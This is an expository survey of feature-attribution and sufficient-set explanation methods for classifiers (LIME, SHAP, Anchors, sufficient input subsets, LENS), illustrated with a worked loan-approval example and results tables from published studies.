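With marginal removal, v is 0.5 for the loan applicant when nothing is known, 0.8 with income, 0.4 with the loan and 0.7 with both. Income adds 0.3 whether it comes first (0.8 − 0.5) or second (0.7 − 0.4), and the loan adds −0.1 in either position. The Shapley values are therefore +0.30 for income and −0.10 for the loan. They sum to 0.2, which is the applicant's score (0.7) minus the population's mean score (0.5).

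These numbers are half the size of LIME's because the comparison is different. LIME compared steady income with no steady income. SHAP compares it with the whole population, half of which has steady income. For any linear model and marginal removal, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between its value and its mean, here 0.6 × (1 − 0.5). (The formula in Lundberg and Lee gives the model's constant term, here 0.3, as the starting point. The values add up to the score only if the starting point is the mean score of 0.5.)

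Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties:

- **Local accuracy:** the starting point and the features' values add up to the classifier's score for the instance.
- **Missingness:** a feature that is absent from the instance gets a value of zero.
- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to every set as it did before, its value does not fall.

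LIME's surrogate with K = 1 broke local accuracy by predicting 0.8 for the applicant.

The proof determines how to share out the values v(S) but leaves the choice of v open. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with conditional removal and treat marginal removal as an approximation. The two choices can give different Shapley values, and both sets of values have all three properties.

Lundberg and Lee also asked 30 people to divide up the sickness score and 52 people to divide up the men's winnings. Their answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with the other methods. This is limited evidence that SHAP explains classifiers well, because Shapley values were designed for sharing out winnings.

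### Estimating Shapley values from queries

The exact formula needs v for every set of features, which means more than a billion sets for 30 features. Sampling avoids this. To estimate one feature's value with marginal removal, one repeats three steps:

1. Draw a random order of the features and a random row of data.
2. Make two copies of that row, and replace the features that come before the chosen one with the instance's values. In one copy only, replace the chosen feature as well.
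3. Query the model on both copies and subtract the scores.

The average difference approaches the Shapley value as the number of samples grows. For the loan applicant's income, the difference is 0.6 if the row has no steady income and 0 if it does, so no single sample equals the Shapley value of 0.3. A feature whose differences vary widely needs many samples.

Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee propose as a faster alternative, estimates all the values together. Like LIME, it fits a weighted linear model to the scores of perturbations, but it chooses the weights so that the coefficients are the Shapley values. A perturbation that keeps s of the M features gets the weight

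(M − 1) / (C(M, s)·s·(M − s)),

where C(M, s) is the number of sets of that size. With four features, the weights are 0.25, 0.125 and 0.25 for keeping one, two and three features. LIME's weights only fall as more features go off, but these rise again when few features are left. Keeping none or all of the features has infinite weight, which forces the surrogate to match the mean score and the instance's score exactly.

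In tests on two decision trees, one using all 10 input features and the other only 3 of 100, Kernel SHAP needed fewer queries than plain sampling to reach a given accuracy. LIME's values could differ substantially from the Shapley values.

### What a positive or negative number means

In LIME, a positive coefficient means that switching the component on raises the surrogate's score for the class. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model diagnoses a patient with flu, and sneezing and headache support the diagnosis while the absence of fatigue opposes it. With more than two classes, LIME explains each class separately, so the same word can support one and oppose another.

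A positive Shapley value means that learning the feature's value raises the average score when the change is averaged over all orders, but the instance may still score higher without the feature. For the patient with fever and cough, each symptom has a Shapley value of +1, yet losing either would raise the score from 2 to 5. The removal test of Khosravi and colleagues, which removes one feature and leaves the rest in place, would class both symptoms as opposing a high score. LIME could give either sign, depending on the kernel width.

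Such disagreements are common. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction.

Neither LIME nor SHAP gives a condition under which the decision holds. The loan applicant can see from the scores of +0.30 and −0.10 that income helped and the loan hurt. The scores alone do not show that every applicant with steady income would have been approved.

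### Closer surrogates and stated errors

In *Which LIME should I trust?*, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) review nearly 50 variants of LIME. Some change the kernel or the surrogate, and others draw perturbations from a generative model. Most papers report an improvement, but it is hard to say which variant is best because half of the variants have no public code and many papers compare a new variant only with the original LIME.

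One recent approach is to replace the linear surrogate. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos fit a decision tree to the perturbations, convert it into a small neural network with gradual instead of abrupt splits, and train it further. They measured fit by R² and run-to-run similarity as before, with a neural network as the classifier:

| Dataset | Fit, linear | Fit, neural tree | Similarity, linear | Similarity, neural tree |
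|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.960 | 0.999 | 0.973 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.920 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.577 | 0.980 | 0.816 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.713 | 0.998 | 0.990 |

The neural tree fitted better on seven of the eight datasets, all but Ames Housing. On California Housing, the linear surrogate gave almost the same coefficients every time but reproduced less than a third of the variation in the classifier's scores, so stability alone is a poor reason to trust an explanation. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* also reports that a non-linear surrogate had lower error than LIME across several classifiers and kernel widths.

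A curved surrogate has no single coefficient for each feature. One way to get a sign for each feature from the neural tree is to take its slope at the instance, which shows the effect of a small change in that feature. Removing the feature can have the opposite effect.

Koriche and colleagues also use a linear surrogate, a weighted sum that must equal the classifier's output at the instance. For a classifier, the surrogate's relevance error is the probability that a random input with the same weighted sum as the instance gets a different label. The surrogate's ordinary error limits this relevance error.

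They compared this method with LIME on ten instances from each of 16 datasets, using five coefficients and 5,000 perturbations in which each yes-or-no feature flipped with a probability of about 27%. The output of LIME's surrogate differed from the classifier's at the instance in all 160 cases. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average gap ranged from 0.026 to 0.783 across datasets. In 7 of the 80 classification cases, the gap exceeded 1, which is enough for the surrogate to indicate the wrong class.

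The table compares LIME with an exact solver for their method, on new perturbations:

| Dataset | Ordinary error, exact | Ordinary error, LIME | Relevance error, exact | Relevance error, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Approval | 0.107 | 0.108 | 0.007 | 0.043 |
| Adult | 0.152 | 0.144 | 0.094 | 0.136 |
| Nomao | 0.227 | 0.190 | 0.225 | 0.405 |
| California Housing | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.017 | 0.022 |

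LIME often has a lower ordinary error than Koriche and colleagues' method because its surrogate does not have to match the classifier's prediction on the instance being explained. LIME's relevance error was higher on 15 of 16 datasets, typically by a factor of 1.3, and equal on the other. More perturbations did not help LIME. On all four datasets where Koriche and colleagues varied the sample size, their method had a lower relevance error with 100 perturbations than LIME had with 100,000.

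The exact solver proved its answer optimal for every instance with up to 69 yes-or-no features. On the six datasets with 149 or more, it did so within two minutes for only 2 of 60 instances. A faster approximate method produced almost the same errors in 0.14 seconds or less.

The limit on the relevance error is loose. With these settings it is 4.79 times the ordinary error, so an ordinary error of 0.152 on Adult guarantees only that the relevance error is below 0.73, while the measured value is 0.094. Both figures also refer to inputs whose features flip independently. Real applicants' features do not vary independently, so a lender could not tell an applicant that 9% of real people with the same weighted sum get the opposite decision.

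## Finding sufficient feature sets by sampling: Anchors and related methods

Unlike LIME and SHAP, a sufficient reason gives a condition under which the decision holds, but finding one requires the model's parameters. In *Anchors* (2018), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who also introduced LIME, search for a condition using only queries to the model.

### Precision and coverage

An anchor is a rule, a list of conditions that the instance meets, such as "has steady income". Altered copies of the instance that also meet the conditions should nearly always get the same decision. Let D be the distribution from which the method draws its copies. For a rule A,

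precision(A) = the probability that a copy gets the same decision as x, when D varies everything except the features in A,

coverage(A) = the probability that a copy meets A, when D varies everything.

A rule is an anchor if its precision is at least τ, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to 0.95. If several rules qualify, the method selects the one with the highest coverage, meaning the one that applies to the most inputs.

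The precision of a black box's rule is never known exactly, only estimated from a sample of copies. The method therefore asks for confidence as well:

P(precision(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ, with δ = 0.05.

In a single test, 59 copies that all keep the decision would be enough, because a rule with a precision below 0.95 produces such a run less than 5% of the time.

For the review "This movie is not bad", which a neural network rates as positive, the anchor is {not, bad}. This anchor applies only to reviews that contain both words. LIME gives "not" a positive coefficient, so a reader might wrongly expect the word to help in "not good" too. For a model of 400 boosted trees on data from the website Lending Club, the anchor for one bad loan was "credit score of 649 or less". The anchor for a good loan with a middling credit score also needed a condition on the amount borrowed.

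Some rules apply to large parts of a population. In the earlier *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), the same three researchers found two rules that together covered 65% of the people in the Adult census data.

Anchors become long near the decision threshold. For one person in Adult with a score of 0.57 for a high income, the anchor needed nine of the twelve features. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that LIME may be more informative in such cases. Anchors can also be empty. According to *Anchors*, in the documentation for the explanation library Alibi, this can happen when one class is much more common than the others, since almost any copy then gets the same label.

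### Spending queries on close calls

The search starts with the empty rule, tries adding each possible condition, and keeps the ten candidates with the highest precision for the next round. Adding a condition never increases a rule's coverage, so once the search has found an anchor, it can drop every candidate that covers less.

Estimating every candidate's precision equally well would waste queries on poor candidates. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler tries to find the best of several slot machines in as few pulls as possible. Each candidate rule is a machine, and each query is a pull that wins if the copy gets the same decision.

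The bandit algorithm, KL-LUCB, keeps a confidence interval for each candidate's precision. If the search keeps only one candidate per round, the algorithm repeatedly samples the candidate with the highest estimated precision and, among the others, the one with the highest upper limit. It stops when the second candidate's upper limit is at most 0.1 above the first's lower limit. The procedure is similar when the search keeps ten candidates. If a chosen rule's interval still contains 0.95, the search draws more copies until the whole interval is above or below 0.95.

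Adding a condition may not raise precision, just as it may not strengthen other probabilistic guarantees. The search doesn't rely on such a rise, because it measures the precision of each candidate afresh. But like the beam search of Wang and colleagues, it can discard two features that matter only in combination.

### Precision depends on how the copies are made

For tables, Ribeiro and colleagues hold the features in the rule fixed and take the rest of the row, as a whole, from a dataset. This is marginal removal. The same-decision probability uses the same count of unchanged decisions but draws the missing features conditionally:

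| Rule for the approved applicant | Precision with marginal draws | Same-decision probability | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Existing loan | 0.5 | 0.9 | 50% |
| Empty rule | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% |

The two figures for the loan differ because half of the copies that keep the loan have no steady income, compared with one in ten real loan holders. Wang and colleagues describe Anchors as an empirical approximation of the same-decision probability that uses local perturbations instead of the data distribution.

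Precision can also be higher than the rate among real applicants. For a declined applicant with a loan and no steady income, {loan} has a precision of 0.5, but the model declines only 10% of real applicants with a loan. The confidence requirement does not help in either case because it only limits sampling error. In this example, even a million queries would only give a more exact estimate of 0.5.

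Implementations also differ in how they sample. Seldon's *anchor tabular*, a reference page for Alibi, describes a sampler that draws training records sharing chosen feature values with the instance, which is closer to conditional removal. With fully conditional draws, the approved applicant's {loan} would have a precision of 0.9. With τ set to 0.85, {loan} would qualify as an anchor with the same coverage as {income}, and the definition would not favor either.

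Alibi also sorts the values of numerical features into bins, and a rule only keeps a feature's value within its bin. If the decision changes within a bin, even a rule that includes every feature can have a precision below 0.95. Alibi still returns the best rule it has found, so a user has to check the precision printed next to it.

For text, the 2018 paper replaces words outside the rule with similar words of the same part of speech. By default, however, its published software replaces each of these words with the placeholder "UNK" with probability one half, as Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022) point out in *A Sea of Words*.

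In one example, a restaurant review has the anchor {great, not, bad, fine}, with a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.12. The coverage means that 12% of the reviews in the collection contain all four words. The precision is calculated from altered copies of this one review, so the model may not rate 97% of the reviews containing those words as positive. Other reviews with the same four words may contain complaints that no copy included.

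For images, Anchors keeps some patches and replaces the rest with parts of another picture. A network still recognised a beagle when its surroundings were replaced with the sea or a human body. This shows what the network ignores, but Ribeiro and colleagues admit that the altered images are quite unrealistic. *GANchors* (David, Keane and Noh, 2019) uses a generative model to produce more realistic ones, but this takes a lot of computation.

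### Turning an anchor into a guarantee

Even if the classifier makes the same decision on every sampled copy of the input, an anchor does not guarantee that decision for every allowed replacement of the other features, because sampling can miss a rare replacement that changes it.

La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021), in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, use a network verifier to find the smallest set of words that must be added to an anchor to guarantee the prediction. The guarantee covers only limited changes to the numbers that represent each word, for instance within a box around its nearest neighbours in meaning. If the changes were unlimited, the explanation would usually have to include the whole text. For one ten-word film review, even quite small changes made all ten words necessary.

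### What Anchors picks on simple text models

Lopardo and colleagues tested Anchors on models whose workings are already known. They analysed an exhaustive version that checks every possible rule, takes the shortest ones with a precision of at least 0.95, and picks the most precise of these. The models represent a text by its word counts, each multiplied by a weight that is larger for words found in few documents. For these models, replacing a word with "UNK" has the same effect as deleting it.

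The exhaustive version never includes a word that has no effect on the model's output, but the standard software, which estimates precision from samples and searches only some of the rules, sometimes does.

Another result is that Anchors can omit a word the model needs if that word occurs many times. Suppose a model rates a review as positive if it contains both "very" and "good". For "Food is very good!", the anchor is {very, good}. If "very" occurs five times, however, the sampler removes each occurrence independently with probability 1/2, so all five are missing from only 1 in 32 copies on average. The rule {good} then has a precision of 31/32, or 0.97, and the explanation omits "very". With four occurrences, the precision would be 15/16, or 0.94, and the explanation would include "very", although the model needs the word equally in both cases. LIME avoids this problem by removing all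 occurrences of a word together.

The result is more reassuring for linear models. Lopardo and colleagues use a normal approximation to show that, under a condition on the model's constant term, the rule contains only words that support the decision, starting with those that contribute most per occurrence. A word outside the rule is present in half of the copies, so adding one occurrence to the rule raises the average score by half of that occurrence's contribution and removes the variation it caused. In a long text, the scores of the copies are roughly normally distributed, so their average and variance determine the precision.

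They compared this prediction with the standard software's output on three sets of reviews. The table gives the overlap between the anchor and the predicted words, where 1 means the two sets are identical. For the neural network, the prediction replaces the linear coefficient with the score's slope with respect to each word.

| Model and reviews | Restaurants | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, all positive reviews | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
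| Linear, score below 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| 3-layer network, all positive reviews | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 3-layer network, score below 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

The overlap is low when the model is confident, because many short rules then reach 0.95 and the software picks among them more or less at random. The words in a single anchor for a confident prediction therefore don't necessarily matter more than the others.

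### Reusing earlier rules

Anchors needs many queries, which is a serious problem with a large language model. In *MAnchors* (2026), Yu, Liu and Zhang report that explaining one sentiment prediction by the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 took 513 seconds on average. Their version stores an unfinished rule, with a precision of about 0.8, for each input that it explains from scratch. For a new input, it looks up the most similar stored input and replaces each condition in its rule with the closest match from the new input. The rule {best} for one positive sentence might become {nice} for another. The usual search then adds conditions until the rule reaches a precision of 0.95 on perturbed copies of the new input.

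This cut the average time for Llama 3 by a factor of 8.7, to 59 seconds, and the number of samples by 87%. For the other models in the main experiments, the speedup was only 1.7 to 2.1 times, partly because they take less time to query. Llama 3's rules grew from 4.3 to 5.4 words on average, since a borrowed condition may not suit the new input, and their coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09.

Both versions ran with δ = 0.6, which requires only 40% confidence that a rule's precision reaches 0.95, whereas the original paper required 95% confidence. The speed comparison is still fair, but the guarantee on the rules' precision is much weaker.

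### Removing features backwards

*What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) uses a fixed baseline instead of random copies. A sufficient input subset is a small set of features that keeps the score at or above a threshold when every other feature is set to its average value. Testing a set takes one query and involves no sampling error, but the result holds for only this one way of filling in the other features.

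The method finds a set in two passes:

1. Start with all features. Repeatedly replace the feature whose loss leaves the highest score with its average, until none are left, and record the order.
2. Start with no features and put them back, beginning with the last one removed, until the score reaches the threshold.

The first pass continues even after the score drops below the threshold, because the score can recover. For example, two features may cancel each other out, so removing one lowers the score and then removing the other restores it.

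Working backwards also helps with features that matter only together. A forward search can miss them, but in a backward search the score falls as soon as one of them is removed. However, a backward search needs many queries. For an image with 784 pixels, the first pass takes about 308,000, although many can run in parallel.

After finding a set, the method replaces all its features with their averages and searches the rest of the input for another. It stops when the remaining features no longer reach the threshold. In one beer review, it found three separate groups of words that were each enough for a neural network to predict a good aroma. The sets never overlap, which keeps their number small but leaves out some alternatives. Luna's four sufficient reasons for admission all include her hometown, so a list of non-overlapping sets could contain only one of them.

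Carter and colleagues prove only that each set is locally minimal (no single feature can be removed without making the set insufficient) and that removing all the sets changes the decision, provided that some features remain.

The method returns nothing when an average input already gets the same decision. In the loan model, the average applicant has a value of 0.5 for both steady income and loan, scores exactly 0.5, and gets approved, so no feature of the real applicant is needed. If the lender raised the threshold to 0.6, the method would return {income}, which scores 0.8 with an average loan value. Carter and colleagues intend the method for unusual decisions, which an average input would not get.

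In tests on beer reviews, sets of the same size chosen by LIME's scores often failed to reach the threshold, as expected, since LIME is not designed to reach it. In a more independent test on 422 DNA datasets, the method's sets were closer than those of the other methods to the known patterns at which particular proteins bind.

The sets can also reveal differences between models of similar accuracy. For handwritten 4s, one network relied on a few connected strokes and another on pixels spread across the whole digit. A set that was sufficient for one network was usually insufficient for the other.

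### A solver that proposes sets

*MiSS*, the method for point clouds, combines a logic solver with sampling. A point cloud represents a three-dimensional object as thousands of points on its surface. The method groups these points into 16 or 40 regions, depending on the dataset, and looks for the smallest set of regions that keeps the label with a chosen probability. It removes a region by replacing it with a patch of similar size from another training object, because deleting the points would leave a hole that the classifier had never seen in training.

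The search first tests each region alone. It then fits a linear surrogate that predicts, from the regions in a set, how often the set keeps the label. The solver uses the surrogate's coefficients to propose a set, and the search tests whether that set is sufficient by sampling, with the same kind of confidence intervals as in Anchors. Each result improves the surrogate. If the set is sufficient, the solver considers only smaller sets from then on; otherwise it rules out the set and all its subsets. When no candidates are left, the smallest sufficient set found is the smallest that exists.

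This conclusion relies on the method's assumption that adding regions never breaks sufficiency. Suppose the target is 95%, regions A and B together keep the label in 96% of copies, and adding C lowers this to 93% because C resembles part of another object. If the solver proposes {A, B, C} first, that set fails, and the search discards {A, B} without testing it. The set the method returns has still passed its sampling check, but a smaller sufficient set may exist.

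The paper compares the method with Anchors on two datasets and two classifiers. Coverage here is the share of randomly sampled sets of regions that contain the explanation, so smaller explanations tend to have higher coverage.

| Dataset, classifier | Precision, Anchors | Precision, MiSS | Coverage, Anchors | Coverage, MiSS | Time, Anchors | Time, MiSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelNet40, PointMLP | 58.6% | 87.0% | 35.2% | 14.9% | 53 s | 39 s |
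| ModelNet40, PointNet | 83.3% | 90.2% | 36.8% | 32.1% | 6 s | 20 s |
| ShapeNet, PointMLP | 93.8% | 95.0% | 50.1% | 45.2% | 20 s | 36 s |
| ShapeNet, PointNet | 95.8% | 97.2% | 48.9% | 46.3% | 8 s | 21 s |

The higher precision comes with lower coverage in every row. Stopping at the first sufficient set, rather than searching for a smallest one, gave almost the same precision and coverage in much less time, for example 4 seconds instead of 36 for PointMLP on ShapeNet. The precision advantage over Anchors does not extend to every kind of data. On a breast cancer table with 30 features, Anchors reached 86% and *MiSS* 80%.

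## What a feature set shows and what feature scores show

The loan applicant has steady income and an existing loan, and gets approved with a score of 0.7. The main methods described so far explain the approval as follows:

| Method | Steady income | Existing loan |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient reason | in the set | outside the set |
| Anchor | in the rule | outside the rule |
| Best set for the expected prediction (2021) | in the set | outside the set |
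| Removal test (2019) | supports: removal lowers 0.70 to 0.64 | opposes: removal raises 0.70 to 0.72 |
| LIME | +0.60 | −0.20 |
| SHAP, marginal removal | +0.30 | −0.10 |
| SHAP, conditional removal | +0.14 | +0.06 |

Income counts in favour of the approval in every row. The loan counts against it under the removal test, LIME and marginal SHAP, but in favour of it under conditional SHAP.

### How the loan gets a positive score

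With conditional removal, the expected prediction is 0.50 with nothing known, 0.72 with income, 0.64 with the loan and 0.70 with both. Averaging over the two orders in which one could reveal the features gives

income: ½ × (0.72 − 0.50) + ½ × (0.70 − 0.64) = 0.14

loan: ½ × (0.64 − 0.50) + ½ × (0.70 − 0.72) = 0.06.

The loan lowers the expected prediction by 0.02 if we already know about the income. If we don't, it raises the expected prediction by 0.14, because nine in ten loan holders have steady income. The loan therefore gets credit as a sign of steady income, which moves 0.16 from income to the loan compared with marginal removal. The removal test of Khosravi and colleagues uses only the difference between 0.70 and 0.72, so it does not give the loan this credit.

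The loan's Shapley value depends on how often loan holders also have steady income. Suppose half the population still has a loan and half has steady income, but the share of loan holders with steady income is q. The loan's Shapley value is then 0.4q − 0.3, which is negative if q is below three quarters and positive if it is above. The lender's formula subtracts 0.2 for a loan whatever q is.

### Features inside and outside a sufficient reason

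A sufficient reason doesn't include features that count against the decision. The loan is outside {income} because, once we fix income, no loan value can change the approval. The loan can still change the score, which would be 0.9 without it. The set would also leave out a feature that the model ignores, such as the applicant's shoe size, so a reader can't tell from the set that the loan counted against the applicant.

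A feature in the set can also have a negative score. In the earlier mortgage example, tenants score 0.4, applicants with a mortgage 0.6 and outright owners 0.9. If the model uses only housing, the sufficient reason for approving someone with a mortgage is {housing}, because the model would decline a tenant. But if 80% of people own outright, 10% have a mortgage and 10% rent, the average score is 0.82. The mortgage then has a Shapley value of −0.22, even though it guarantees approval, because the applicant's score of 0.6 is below that average.

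### Redundant words

Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020) compare feature sets and feature scores in *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations*, using invented models that rate reviews from −1 to 1. They wrote the models' rules, so they know how each model reaches its output. Their sets are minimal sufficient subsets, which are words that give the same rating as the whole review when the other words are missing, with no smaller subset that does the same. This condition is weaker than a guarantee over all possible replacements of the missing words, but it requires the exact rating to stay the same, not just the decision.

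One model returns 0.9 if a film review contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. A review with both "good" and "nice" scores 0.7. The minimal set is {nice}, while the Shapley values are 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good":

nice: ½ × (0.7 − 0) + ½ × (0.7 − 0.6) = 0.4

good: ½ × (0.6 − 0) + ½ × (0.7 − 0.7) = 0.3.

The Shapley values alone don't show whether the model needs both words. A model that simply added 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good" would give the same two values, but deleting "good" would lower its score to 0.4, while deleting it in the actual model changes nothing. The minimal set distinguishes the two models, because it is {nice} for the actual model and {nice, good} for the additive one. However, a reader who sees only {nice} doesn't learn that "good" would keep the score at 0.6 if "nice" were missing.

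The contrast is sharper for a review that scores 0.9 and calls a film "nice" and "very good". The minimal set is {very, good}. Deleting "nice" leaves the score at 0.9, while deleting "very" lowers it to 0.7. Yet the Shapley values are 0.42 for "good", 0.37 for "nice" and 0.12 for "very", so "nice" seems to matter about three times as much as "very". "Nice" gets its high value from shortened versions of the review in which it is the only praise left.

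*Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) calls Shapley values "neighbourhood" explanations, because they average over many reduced versions of the input, and calls minimal sets "pointwise" explanations of one input. The thesis treats both as correct, but warns that people may find a weighted average over all subsets hard to interpret and just compare the sizes and signs of the numbers.

The minimal sets also depend on which output they have to preserve. If we only wanted to keep the rating above 0.5, "good" or "nice" alone would be enough for either review, and "very" would not appear in any minimal set.

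### Features that cancel out, and effects of deletion

The other models rate beers. "Amazing" is worth 1, "good" and "refreshing" 0.6, "peculiar" −0.3, "bad" −0.6 and "horrible" −1. Each of these words applies to the nearest remaining mention of taste, smell or appearance. If several words apply to the same aspect, the model uses the strongest value when they all have the same sign and adds the values up otherwise.

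The first beer model adds the scores for the three aspects and limits the total to between −1 and 1. A beer with an amazing appearance, a good smell and a bad taste scores 1 + 0.6 − 0.6 = 1. The minimal set that Camburu and colleagues give is {amazing, appearance}, which leaves out smell and taste. The Shapley values include all three aspects. Under the stated rules, "good" gets +0.33 and "bad" gets −0.30 (the paper prints 0.40 and −0.23), which shows that the two words have opposite effects but not that these cancel exactly. The word "smell" also gets 0.15 and "taste" only 0.03, although the model treats the aspects alike.

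Shapley values can also reflect the effect of removing words more than how the model processed the full text. Another model, which returns only the score for smell, gives −0.3 to "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell". The minimal set {peculiar, smell} contains exactly the words the model used to get that score. But "Tastes" has a Shapley value of +0.26, twice the size of the −0.13 for "peculiar", because removing "Tastes" leaves smell as the nearest aspect to "horrible" and the score drops to −1.

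If we replace "horrible" with "amazing", the smell still scores −0.3, but the value of "Tastes" changes from +0.26 to −0.33. (The paper prints +0.02 for the new value, which would follow from taking 1 − 0.3 as −0.7.) Deleting "Tastes" now lets "amazing" raise the smell score. The value changes sign because of an opinion about taste, which has no effect on the model's smell score for the full review.

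Deletion can distort sets as well. A third model returns the score for taste, and gives 1 to a review that calls the taste "amazing" and then uses the same word for the smell. It has two minimal sets, each with "Tastes" and one occurrence of "amazing". The set with the second occurrence is misleading, because that "amazing" describes the taste only after "smell" is deleted. The Shapley values are less misleading here, at 0.42 for the first "amazing" and 0.08 for the second. By the same rules, {amazing, smell} is also enough for the beer with the amazing appearance, though Camburu and colleagues don't list that set.

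In other cases, several minimal sets correctly describe the model. "Tastes good, refreshing" scores 0.6 for taste. Its minimal sets are {Tastes, good} and {Tastes, refreshing}, and its Shapley values are 0.4 for "Tastes" and 0.1 for each adjective. The two sets show that the adjectives can replace each other, which the equal Shapley values do not. But many methods return only one set. The method of Carter and colleagues would also return only one here, because its sets never overlap and both of these contain "Tastes".

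Having both kinds of explanation helps in several of these cases. For the film review, {nice} shows that "good" is redundant, and the 0.3 shows that the model responds to "good" when no stronger word is present. For the beer, the opposite scores of two words outside the minimal set suggest that they cancel each other out. The approved applicant would learn from {income} that the approval doesn't depend on the loan, and from the marginal SHAP value of −0.10 that the loan lowered the score.

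Camburu and colleagues argue that such problems probably carry over to neural networks, which also learn simple word rules. Their examples show that the two kinds of explanation can differ, but not how often they do in trained models. They also object to tests that judge both kinds of method by a single list of the features that truly matter, because the right list depends on what the explanation is meant to show.

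### Sufficiency as a common measure

Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, propose describing both kinds of explanation with two probabilities. For a condition c and a decision y,

sufficiency = P(the model decides y | c holds)

necessity = P(c holds | the model decides y).

Sufficiency and necessity both depend on the distribution of the inputs. In the loan population, everyone with steady income gets approved and everyone approved has steady income, so the condition "steady income" has a sufficiency and a necessity of 1. For "existing loan", both are 0.9, but they fall to 0.5 if we draw income and loans independently.

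An anchor's precision is the sufficiency of its rule. Shapley values can also be expressed in terms of sufficiency if the output is a yes-or-no decision. The average output with the features in S fixed is then the probability of the decision, which is the sufficiency of S. A feature's Shapley value is therefore the average amount by which fixing it increases the sufficiency of the features already fixed.

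Restricting the output to yes or no changes the loan's Shapley value. With marginal removal, the approval rate is 0.5 when nothing or only the loan is fixed, and 1 when income is fixed, with or without the loan. The loan lowers the score but never changes a decision, so its Shapley value is −0.10 for the score and 0 for the decision. With conditional removal, fixing only the loan raises the approval rate from 0.5 to 0.9, and the loan's Shapley value for the decision is +0.2.

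Watson and colleagues also describe LENS, a method that searches all the conditions and returns every minimal one whose sufficiency reaches a chosen level. It also reports how many of the cases with the same decision meet at least one of these conditions. Lowering the required level admits more conditions and covers more cases. Since the number of feature subsets doubles with each extra feature, the search is practical only for short lists of features. To explain a spam filter, Watson and colleagues treated each email as about ten parts, such as the sender and the subject line.

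They compared LENS with the features that SHAP ranked highest, on 50 credit applications and 25 emails. At every size from one to nine features, the best set from LENS had higher sufficiency. This is unsurprising because LENS, unlike SHAP, searches for sufficiency. But it shows that the k features with the largest Shapley values need not be the best set of k features. In the film review, similarly, the words "good" and "nice" had the largest values but could not produce the review's output of 0.9.

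One of their text examples shows that a word that is sufficient by itself can stop being sufficient when other words are present. A network correctly rated the seven-word text "you better choose paul verhoeven even watched" as negative. When placeholders replaced all the other words, "choose" alone or "even" alone was enough for a negative rating, while Anchors returned a six-word rule. But replacing only "choose" in the full text made the rating positive, although "even" and the other five words were still there.

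### Three meanings of "necessary"

Authors agree less on how to define necessity than on how to define sufficiency. Under Watson and colleagues' definition, having a loan is 90% necessary for approval because 90% of approved people have one, even though the model would have approved all of them without it. The definition measures how common a condition is among people who received the decision, not whether the decision depended on it.

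A second definition is closer to a contrastive reason: a feature is necessary if changing it alone can reverse the decision. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, use this version to test LIME and SHAP. A third, from *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024), calls a set necessary if removing it brings the average score close to the population's mean. For the loan applicant, with conditional removal, the three definitions give:

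| Test of necessity | Steady income | Existing loan |
|---|---|---|
| Share of approved people who have it | 100% | 90% |
| Can changing it alone reverse the approval? | yes | no |
| Distance from the mean score after removing it | 0.14 | 0.22 |

In the last row, smaller distances mean greater necessity. Even income is not fully necessary there, because the loan still gives some information about income, which keeps the expected prediction at 0.64.

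Mothilal and colleagues took the three features that LIME or SHAP ranked highest for each of 200 instances from each dataset. To measure necessity, they let a search program change one of these features and counted how often it could reverse the decision. To measure sufficiency, they kept that feature fixed, let the program change everything else, and checked how much less often it succeeded.

On a German credit dataset with 20 features, no top-ranked feature had a necessity above 50%, and many were below 30%. Changing the features outside the top three reversed the decision almost every time. That comparison favours the other features, because there are 17 of them against one top feature, but even changing all three top features together did not always reverse the decision. Sufficiency was close to zero on this dataset and on Adult. With the top feature fixed, the program could still reverse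 nearly every decision. On Lending Club data, the lender's own grade for the loan dominated the rankings, and changing it was almost always enough to reverse a decision, but its sufficiency was still below 20%.

The sufficiency test is severe, because a single change to the other features that reverses the decision counts against the feature, however unlikely that change is in practice. A low result therefore means that a reader can't assume the top feature guarantees the decision, but it doesn't mean that LIME or SHAP scored the features wrongly. Necessity mostly followed the rankings, so changing a higher-ranked feature was usually more likely to reverse the decision. One exception was LIME's second feature on Adult, usually education.

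*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* illustrates the difference between sufficient and necessary sets with a network that detects bleeding in brain scans. In scans with several bleeds, the sufficient sets marked one or two, because these were enough for the network's prediction. The necessary sets marked at least part of every bleed, because any bleed left intact would have kept the prediction high. A doctor who took the sufficient set as a map of the bleeding would miss some of it. Common scoring methods, including a version of SHAP, often found sufficient regions but not necessary ones.

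The paper proposes looking for small sets that are both sufficient and necessary. It does this by minimising a weighted sum of two distances, one between the original score and the score when only the set remains, the other between the mean score and the score when only the set is missing. With equal weights, this maximises a lower bound on the Shapley value of the whole set in a game with two players, the set and everything outside it. The result therefore doesn't carry over to the scores that SHAP gives single features.

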